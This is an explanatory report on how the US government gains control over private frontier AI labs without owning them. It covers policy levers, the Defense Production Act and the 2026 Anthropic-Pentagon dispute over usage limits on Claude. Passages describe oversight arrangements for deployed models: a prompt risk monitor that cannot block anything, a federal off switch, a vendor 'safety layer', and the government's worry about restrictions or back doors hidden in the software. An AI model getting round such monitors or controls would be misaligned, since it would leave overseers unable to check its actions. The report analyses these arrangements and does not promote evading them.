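# Soft nationalization: how governments gain control of private AI labs without owning them

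## What soft nationalization means and how to recognize it

Soft nationalization is the growth of state control over a company's decisions while the company stays privately owned. In formal nationalization, the state takes legal ownership of a company or its assets. The term "soft nationalization" is used mainly for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the question of how long such companies can stay under private control mostly interested specialists until early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly fell out over military use of Anthropic's models.

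Governments still formally nationalize companies. In *The New Wave of Nationalization*, Mulder (2026) estimates that governments took over between $239 billion and $544 billion in assets from 2016 to 2026, and calls the current pace the fastest in 50 years. Some governments confiscate the assets and others pay compensation. In some of Mulder's cases, the state never becomes the owner but forces a sale from one private party to another. In all of these cases ownership changes, and an outsider can look up who owns the company before and after.

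A government can take control of a company without taking ownership. In September 2022, Germany placed the German refinery stakes of Rosneft, the Russian oil company, under state trusteeship. Rosneft still owned the stakes but lost operational control, according to The Moscow Times' *Europe Should Beat Russia at Its Own Nationalization Game* (2026). Ownership is a bundle of separate rights to sell the asset, collect the profits, and tell the managers what to do, and a government can take the last of these without the others. It can also take the rest later, as Germany did with Gazprom's German subsidiary, which it placed under trusteeship in April 2022 and later nationalized in full.

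Lawyers have older words for this. UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a guide by the UN's trade and development body to how investment treaties treat takings of foreign property, gives four elements that must all be present for an "indirect expropriation":

- the act is attributable to the state;
- it interferes with property rights or other protected interests;
- the interference is so severe that the rights lose all or most of their value, or the owner loses control;
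- the owner nevertheless keeps the legal title or physical possession.

When this happens through a series of separate acts, it is usually called "creeping expropriation". That is close to what people mean by soft nationalization, but the legal test is much harder to meet. A tribunal asks whether the owner has lost nearly everything and deserves compensation. A lab could give up its say over military use to the government, keep all its commercial revenue, and fall far short of meeting that test.

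### Thirteen sets of levers

Cheng and Katzke (2024) proposed the term for AI in *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis. They aimed to describe what the US government would probably do, and said explicitly that they recommended none of it. They sorted the government's tools into thirteen sets of "policy levers", each ranging from light measures to heavy ones.

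| What the levers act on | A light version | A heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Data feeds on key metrics and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Absorption of labs or teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on training above a set size |
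| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on uses and misuse | A state agency that decides every use |
| Compute (chips and data centers) | Reports on chips and large clusters | State ownership of the major clusters |
| Personnel | Security clearances for key staff | State employment, at the extreme by conscription |
| Research findings | Classification of some research | State ownership of intellectual property |
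| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Attack exercises run by government auditors |
| Containment | Isolated environments for testing | A federal off switch for running systems |
| Shares | A minority stake of 10–25% | A full buyout |
| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

Many of the levers have precedents. The liaisons resemble the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants, and the government chose executives when it intervened in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

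The measures in the table range from incident reports, which banks and airlines already file, to a full buyout at the right end of the share row. A full buyout is formal nationalization under any definition. The table's ranking from light to heavy is rougher than it looks. For example, a security clearance is a mild requirement on paper, but it effectively bans a researcher who fails to get one.

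Cheng and Katzke thought a formal takeover was unlikely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI, though according to a footnote in *Soft Nationalization* he also left room for contracts and voluntary agreements. Cheng and Katzke gave three reasons for their view. First, officials would expect the United States to lose its lead after a takeover, because a single owner means fewer competitors, weaker incentives and fewer technical approaches being tried at once. Second, the companies were very large. In 2024, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which had about 80% of the market for AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. Taking over only the AI labs would be easier, but the big technology companies had integrated those labs into the rest of their business. Third, a takeover is unnecessary,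 because the government has little reason to take on the legal and political difficulties of ownership if a combination of lighter levers gives it what it wants for national security.

The argument from size has weakened the most. It still fits Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, and a government could buy either without dismantling a search engine or an office-software business. The politics have shifted too. By June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was arguing for a 50% public stake in large AI companies, and Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, was telling other technology executives that the government would nationalize their companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for public ownership outright in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (this is Nathan Sanders, not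 the senator).

None of this weakens the argument that a takeover is unnecessary, which seems the strongest of the three. In the discussion under their post, the authors write that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government is probably interested only in certain kinds of control.

### The quarrel over the name

Readers of the post liked the analysis better than the label. One commented that some of the levers, such as government contracts and certain forms of oversight, do not amount to soft nationalization by themselves. Most American industries are heavily regulated, and few people would say that the state has softly nationalized them. The same reader worried that people who are content for the government to monitor AI labs may balk at hearing this called a kind of nationalization. Another reader thought that the term fell somewhere between industrial policy,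 regulation and nationalization, and that without clear boundaries it would confuse more than it clarified.

The authors mostly conceded the point. They had wanted one label for the whole range of government involvement, but they agreed that it describes many individual levers poorly, especially monitoring and oversight.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a polemic from a free-market think tank, adds to the confusion with a second usage. It reserves "hard" nationalization for outright government ownership and uses "soft" for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. By that definition, a small shareholding with no say in the company counts as soft nationalization, but an order to pull a model off the market does not. This is backwards for anyone interested in control. The article does, however, give a good example of a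 stake that carries control. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That control came from a veto, which the government could have held without any claim on the profits.

### A test: who can say no, and can they afford to?

The objection about contracts is correct as far as it goes. Whether a contract shifts control depends on the contract, and on what happens to a company that declines it, so no list of levers can settle the matter. It is more useful to look at the decisions themselves. For a frontier lab, six matter most:

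- Training: which models does the lab build, and how large?
- Release: when does a model leave the lab, and who gets it?
- Permitted use: what may customers, the military included, do with it?
- Staff: who may work on it?
- Compute: how many chips does the lab get, and what does it run on them?
- Profits: how much may investors earn, and where does the money go?

These are the lab's decision rights. For each one, an observer needs to know who can say no and whether the company could withstand the consequences of refusing a government request.

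A veto is a better guide to control than a job title or a seat on a committee. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still makes a difference. The power to warn, audit or recommend is not enough, and the paper calls a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The paper is about safety decisions in and around AI companies, but its standard also applies fairly well to governments. By that standard, an agency that reads a lab's test results has gained information, but it has no decision right until it can hold up the release.

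Whether a lab can bear the consequences of refusing matters because most of the levers leave its formal right to refuse intact. Suppose the Pentagon offers a lab a contract with a term that the lab dislikes. If the lab would lose only that one customer by refusing, it has kept its say over permitted use, and the first commenter is right that nothing resembling nationalization has taken place. But if refusing would also close the rest of the federal market to the lab, scare off commercial customers who sell to the government, and put its export licenses in doubt, few boards of directors would refuse, even though they still could.

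Model release is a real case where the two answers differ. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. One clause rules out reading the order as authority for a mandatory license, so a lab can decline. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that saw this happen has reason to wonder what the government would do if it declined to give early access. The Cairo Review relays reports that several AI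 executives now believe officials expect early access as standard practice.

Control is a matter of degree, and the test measures it separately for each right at each lab. A government might have the final say over military use at one company but leave its hiring and profits alone. Soft nationalization, in the sense that survives the commenters' objection, is under way when at least one of these rights is passing to the state. When the state holds the main ones in practice, the lab has become a de facto government project, whoever owns its shares.

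Ordinary regulation mostly falls outside the definition of soft nationalization. When a published rule binds every developer alike, a company knows in advance what compliance will cost and can make its own choices within the rule's limits. Investment treaties make a similar distinction. UNCTAD cites a 2009 agreement between Colombia and India under which non-discriminatory measures for public welfare do not count as expropriation, except in rare and severe cases. Official discretion over one company's next release, by contrast, does fall within the definition. A licensing law that covers everyone but leaves each decision to an official's judgment is a borderline case, and the test would count it as a transfer of the release right.

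This test is hard to apply for two reasons. First, people will disagree about whether a company could bear the consequences of refusing the government. Second, when a lab and the government want the same thing, an observer cannot tell which would have prevailed in a dispute. Open disputes are therefore much better evidence than contracts and press releases, even though they are rare and probably unrepresentative.

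### The government offices involved

On the government's side, the White House sets policy, and several of its advisers have a role in reviewing models. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, is the military customer. Its National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Department of Commerce administers export controls on advanced technology and houses the government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now has a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently had CAISI officials report to it informally. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting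 to the White House* (2026) describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. The Department of Energy has had a smaller role so far. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told it to work with the defense and intelligence agencies and with industry on the security of data centers.

### Forms of centralization

As decision rights collect in fewer hands, the development of frontier AI becomes more centralized. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) names nationalized developers, a separate government project and a public-private partnership as routes that Washington could take. Sorted by who ends up building the models and who directs them, the possible outcomes are these:

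- Supervised labs: several private labs compete under one government's control of release and use.
- Favoured lab: the state backs one private lab, and the others fall behind or find themselves shut out.
- Single national project: the country's frontier labs merge, or pool their compute and staff, under state direction.
- Government-run lab: the state owns and staffs a lab of its own and trains frontier models there.
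- International project: several governments develop frontier AI through a joint body, such as the US-led allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which private developers would eventually join.

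## Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

Few American laws let the government order a private company to do business with it. The main one is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, and has renewed ever since. A company under such an order keeps its owners and managers but loses some freedom to choose its customers or set its terms.

### The three surviving titles

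The act began with seven titles. Congress kept three and let four expire when it first renewed the act in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The expired titles included powers to requisition property (Title II) and to cap prices and wages (Title IV).

The power to compel companies is in Title I, "priorities and allocations". The president can use it to make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other work, and to decide who gets scarce goods.

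Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to support companies that expand the supply of something essential to national defense. The government can also use it to buy shares. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion from a single pandemic law. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

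Title VII defines the Act's terms and lets the government demand information from companies. The government can also sponsor voluntary agreements among rival companies, which then have a defense against antitrust suits, and keep a reserve of industry executives to call into government service.

Most of the recent growth has been in Title III. The Biden administration used it for munitions and clean energy, and the second Trump administration has used it for minerals and natural gas. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes administrations of both parties for using the act to subsidize favored industries under an ever-wider definition of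 national defense. That description of the spending seems fair. But a company can turn down a subsidy, so a lab in a dispute with the government has more to fear from Title I.

### A rated order, step by step

The everyday tool of Title I is the rated order, a government order that a company must fill ahead of its other customers. It works like this:

1. An agency, usually the Defense Department, sends the company a purchase order with a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules for rated orders. The rating is DO or, for the most urgent programs, DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of commercial work.
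2. The company answers in writing, within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must accept unless it has a recognized ground for refusal, and it may not charge the government more than it charges comparable customers.
3. The company reschedules its work. If a rated order and a commercial order compete for the same capacity, the commercial order waits. A section of Title VII protects the company if the delayed customer sues for damages.
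4. The company puts the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to do the job. A lab that rents its chips would pass the rating to its cloud provider, which might then have to push back other tenants.

The grounds for refusal are in a Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13. A company must turn down an order that it cannot fill by the delivery date, and must then offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also turn down an order that would disrupt rated orders of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. In some other cases it has a choice, and may refuse if:

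- the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment;
- the company does not supply the item or perform the service;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

Labs sometimes keep their strongest models for internal research. A lab that has never sold access to such a model could cite the own-use ground to refuse a rated order for it.

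These optional grounds are weaker than they look, however, because the executive branch wrote them and can suspend them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes that they apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise (Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

A willful violation of Title I is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order risks being held in contempt.

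### Jumping the queue and dividing the supply

Agencies routinely use priority ratings, including for software and IT services, and Rozenshtein regards this part of Title I as well established. It transfers little control. Suppose a lab can serve 100 units of AI a day, its commercial customers use all of them, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 30. The lab must serve those 30 units first, leaving 70 for its commercial customers. If those customers had been using only 60 units, the order would not reduce their use.

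The lab can also adapt by raising prices, renting more chips, or moving some chips from training to serving customers. The order affects only the lab's decisions about compute. The lab still decides what to train, when to release it and, as long as the government buys on standard terms, what customers may do with it.

The same section, 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), contains two much stronger powers. The president can make any company capable of the work accept a contract for it, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used these powers to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used them to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits.

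Courts have had few chances to rule on how far these powers go. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He described its broad wording as the kind executive branch lawyers slip into a bill when nobody is watching.

Commerce Department rules allow three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders. An allotment limits how much of an item a given program may use. A directive requires a company to take or stop an action, and can divert materials or facilities from one purpose to another.

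A directive could reduce the number of labs at the frontier. In a second toy example, Lab A and Lab B each rent 100 units of training chips, and training a competitive model takes at least 80. If the government directs the cloud companies to move 40 of Lab B's units to Lab A, Lab B has 60 left, too few to train a competitive model.

| | Chips before | Chips after | Able to train a competitive model? |
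|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 100 | 140 | Yes |
| Lab B | 100 | 60 | No |

There is now one frontier developer instead of two, although no shares have changed hands. Lab A has become what this report calls a favoured lab. Lab B can still sell its existing models, but they will fall further behind with each new generation.

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips might well pass the scarcity test, though Lab B's lawyers would reply that the Pentagon had all the chips it needed and that only Lab A was short. A court might also decide that moving chips between two companies does not count as controlling general distribution. The conditions would then not apply, and Lab B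 could lose before the court considered its argument about scarcity.

### How two administrations used the act on AI

President Biden used the mildest of these powers, Title VII, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report on the training of their most powerful models, the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and their model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

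Biden's rule did not let officials block a model, so it transferred no decision right to them. Republicans still called it overreach. The rule also set a precedent that, as Rozenshtein notes, would make it harder for an AI company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all.

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, the second Trump administration's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. They disagreed over two limits in Anthropic's military contract, which barred the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance. In the available reporting, Hegseth did not say which title of the act he had in mind, but only Title I fits a threat to make a company hand over its technology on the government's terms.

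He never carried out the threat. Baker has observed that a power of this kind can get results merely by being available, so the threat may have had an effect even without an order.

In September 2026, Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other national security laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, Fox News). Experts warned in the same article that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models.

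### Claude without the contract limits

Rozenshtein argues that the legality of an order would depend on what the government demanded. The government would more likely have demanded the same Claude without the contract terms that restricted its use. It could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions.

It is unsettled whether the Defense Production Act lets the government force a company to supply something it does not currently make, or only redirect what the company already sells. According to Rozenshtein, some agencies, including Homeland Security and its disaster-relief arm FEMA, hold that the government can make a company supply something new. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. Companies can by default refuse an order for an item "not supplied," which also favors the narrower view, but only partly,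 because the Commerce Department can override that right.

A lot therefore depends on whether Claude without the contract limits is a new product. The government would say it is not, because the weights and capabilities are identical and only the contract differs. On that view, it could use a rated order or the allocation power, with its broad language about conditions. Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone.

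The regulation gives Anthropic another argument against a rated order, because a buyer who rejects its usage policy is arguably refusing the company's established terms of sale. The Pentagon originally accepted those terms, so it is harder to call them an excuse invented for the dispute. But Commerce could direct that this objection does not apply, and the government might avoid it altogether by using its allocation power.

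Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who had studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein gives the government a slight edge because the act's allocation language is so broad. That seems right based on the statute alone.

The major questions doctrine, which makes courts skeptical when the executive branch claims vast power based on ambiguous wording, could help Anthropic. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Anthropic could argue that control over the uses of frontier AI is such a power, and that Congress never granted it because it wrote the act with steel mills and tank factories in mind.

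The government would reply that this statute is openly about directing the economy, so Congress plainly intended some compulsion. It could also cite Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security. This reply becomes weaker as a demand goes further beyond priority access to an existing product.

### An order to retrain the model

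A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The act's wording gives the government some support, since its definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, and government lawyers could describe retraining that way. A court would still have to accept that Congress meant to let the president order a company to redesign its product against its will.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps and does not itself authorize the government to compel production. The Defense Production Act does, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger legal position than the FBI did.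 Even so, the case shows that judges can resist making a company build something that defeats the purpose of its own product.

An order to retrain a model would also raise a free-speech problem that an order to change contract terms would mostly avoid. The First Amendment generally forbids the government from compelling speech. If training a model to refuse certain requests is an editorial choice, an order to remove those refusals would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression.

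But several justices in that case questioned how far the principle extends. Justice Barrett asked whether a platform's owners are still expressing anything once they hand the decisions to an AI tool. A government lawyer could add that the Pentagon wants a tool for its own use, and that nobody would mistake the output of a classified military system for Anthropic's opinions. Anthropic could reply that it objects to being forced to build the tool, regardless of who sees the output. The law is unsettled, and Rozenshtein does not predict which side would win.

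Because noncompliance with either order is a crime, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts sometimes grant within days. While it waited for a ruling, Anthropic could delete a contract term in an afternoon and restore it if it won, but retraining would take longer, and a win would not necessarily get the retrained weights back from the Pentagon.

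### Outright seizure

The company still runs its own business under all of these orders. A president who wanted to put officials in charge of a lab would face an obstacle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court held, six to three, that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him the power to do so.

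The requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force at the time, but Truman's lawyers had passed over it because they considered its procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. Congress let the title expire the following year, so a president who wants to seize a lab today has less statutory support than Truman did. A provision of the Selective Service Act still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. But it covers "articles or materials" for the armed forces, a phrase that does not easily describe an AI model running in a data center.

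*Youngstown* also matters for orders that stop short of seizure. In an influential concurrence, Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. A rated order for an existing service has clear authorization. If a court decided that the act does not cover forced retraining, the president would have to rely on inherent powers, which the Court found did not justify Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

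The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even lawfully, and for a leading lab that sum could be enormous. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses at a coal mine it had temporarily taken over during the Second World War. Model weights probably count as property too, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property.

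Diverting supply costs the government much less. In 1918 it requisitioned a steel company's entire output for the year, so a buyer called Omnia lost a valuable contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court refused Omnia any compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract.

Lab B in the toy example would be in a similar position. The government would have to pay Lab B for any chips it took from the lab, but Lab B might get nothing if the government told a cloud company to rent chips to Lab A instead of Lab B. A government that wanted to reshape the industry at low cost would have good reason to choose the second method.

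### Expiry in December 2026

Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it, and lately Congress has renewed it for a few months at a time. The act expired at the end of September 2025 and wasn't renewed until November. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, the expiry date given in the Congressional Research Service's August report.

Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), has since moved that date to December 11, 2026. The president signed the bill on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act was therefore still in force in the first week of December 2026 but was due to expire within days.

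A longer renewal has been moving through the House. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, on February 25, the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. The timing looks like a coincidence, since much of the bill deals with loans and minerals. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on April 15. It would extend the act to September 2031 and change Title I in several ways, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026):

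- The president could use the main powers only when "necessary" for national defense. Current law has "necessary or appropriate".
- The powers would have to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared.
- Control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market could last no more than one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.
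- The maximum fine for a violation would rise from $10,000 to $100,000.

How much this would protect a lab depends on how broadly the emergency condition applies. The Congressional Research Service treats it as a limit on Title I generally. On that reading, Hegseth could not have threatened a Title I order without an emergency to cite. But the bill puts the condition in section 101(b), which restricts the use of the powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". A compulsory contract with one AI company does not obviously do that. If the condition limits only that use, which fits the text better, Hegseth's threat would not have required an emergency.

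Even the broad reading leaves the president a lot of discretion, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are in force at any time. Removing "or appropriate" might matter more, because the change would apply to the allocation power, whose loose wording was the government's best argument for getting Claude on its own terms.

One clause of the bill, however, would let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. A regulation sets out the grounds for refusing a rated order, so if frontier models count as a critical technology, an agency might be able to waive those grounds when a lab needed them.

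It is unclear whether any of this will become law. In June, Davidson offered the bill's text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, with an added provision to keep the government's stake in any company under 15% when it buys shares with Title III money (House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama offered a rival amendment that would extend the act to 2031 with no new limits.

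The House adopted a renewal under the name of a third member, French Hill. Its one-line description in the list of amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* would fit either version. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that the defense bill then passed by 216 votes to 212, with a provision renewing the act through 2031. In August, no senator had introduced a companion to H.R. 7688. In early October, the two chambers were still reconciling their versions of the defense bill, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

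If Congress does not renew the act by December 11, the government cannot issue new Title I orders until it does. Some sections have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them, 50 U.S.C. § 4558, covers voluntary agreements among competitors. The government could therefore still sponsor an arrangement for rival labs to pool research or computing power, with some protection from antitrust law, if the labs agreed to join.

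## Military contracts and the threat of exclusion

The Defense Department can put pressure on an AI lab without using an emergency law. Like any large customer, it can refuse to buy unless it gets the terms it wants. Unlike other customers, it can also bar a supplier from defense work as a security risk and make its other contractors drop that supplier. It did this to Anthropic in 2026, and the lawsuits that followed show in unusual detail how a lab and the military divide control over a model.

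### Who controls a model on a military network

Most of the detail comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, since March 2025.

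After handing the finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, because nobody can patch a deployed model like ordinary software. The cloud providers and the department then test the replacement before the department approves it.

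Anthropic had a say over permitted uses. Its policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always included the two limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see what the department did with Claude.

In 2026 the Pentagon insisted on an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's own policy says. For Claude Gov, the clause would have changed one line of this table:

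| Decision | Under Anthropic's policy | Under an any-lawful-use clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the military may use the model for | Anthropic sets limits by contract | The law sets the limits |
| Where the model runs | The department and its contractors | The same |
| Who sees the prompts | The department's side only | The same |
| Whether a new version goes into service | The department, after tests | The same |
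| How a new version behaves | Anthropic, through training | The same |

That clause matters a lot because the government's own lawyers will usually decide what the law allows inside a classified program. Previously, a supplier that objected to a particular use could point to its contract. With the clause in place, it can only complain or stop supplying new versions.

### The 2025 awards and the deals that followed

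In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won awards with the same maximum that summer. Actual orders can come to much less. In August, Anthropic also agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government under a deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government.

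That fall the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction first. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. From then on, any lab that wanted new defense work had to give up its say over military uses.

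In late February Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. xAI had recently signed a contract to bring its model, Grok, into classified settings. The Pentagon was also speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google, whose models it already used for unclassified work. Google would have to allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes", the terms Anthropic had rejected.

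OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei had just lost the customer to a rival, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. The layer gives OpenAI a technical veto that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov if OpenAI operates it, but it preserves very little control if the department can disable it.

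### Two refused uses

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December 2025 to early March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged polite emails and draft contract language about these two restrictions.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He described both limits as judgments about how the models behave, and said he was not second-guessing the department's operations. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

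At the February 24 meeting where he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He also said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by Friday, February 27, he might instead designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work.

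These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other implies that it is too valuable to lose. A defense official made the second point to Axios, saying "we need them and we need them now".

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had stopped using Claude or begun to do so.

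Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side argued

The government's argument starts with the claim that the president and the defense secretary should decide how the military fights, because they answer to voters and a software vendor does not. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

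The department also said it could not rely on a supplier that might object during an operation, and it cited two incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

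The last part of the argument is that the department has to trust Anthropic if it depends on the company's models, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model and Anthropic trains each new version. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of restrictions inside the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic had forfeited the department's trust by attacking it in the press during private negotiations.

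Anthropic replied that it had no back door into deployed models, and the government produced no evidence of one. Anthropic also said its two limits had never stopped a mission. Amodei denied that the company had objected to the Maduro operation and told the department so before the designation. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said a dissatisfied department could buy from someone else without applying a label that the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries.

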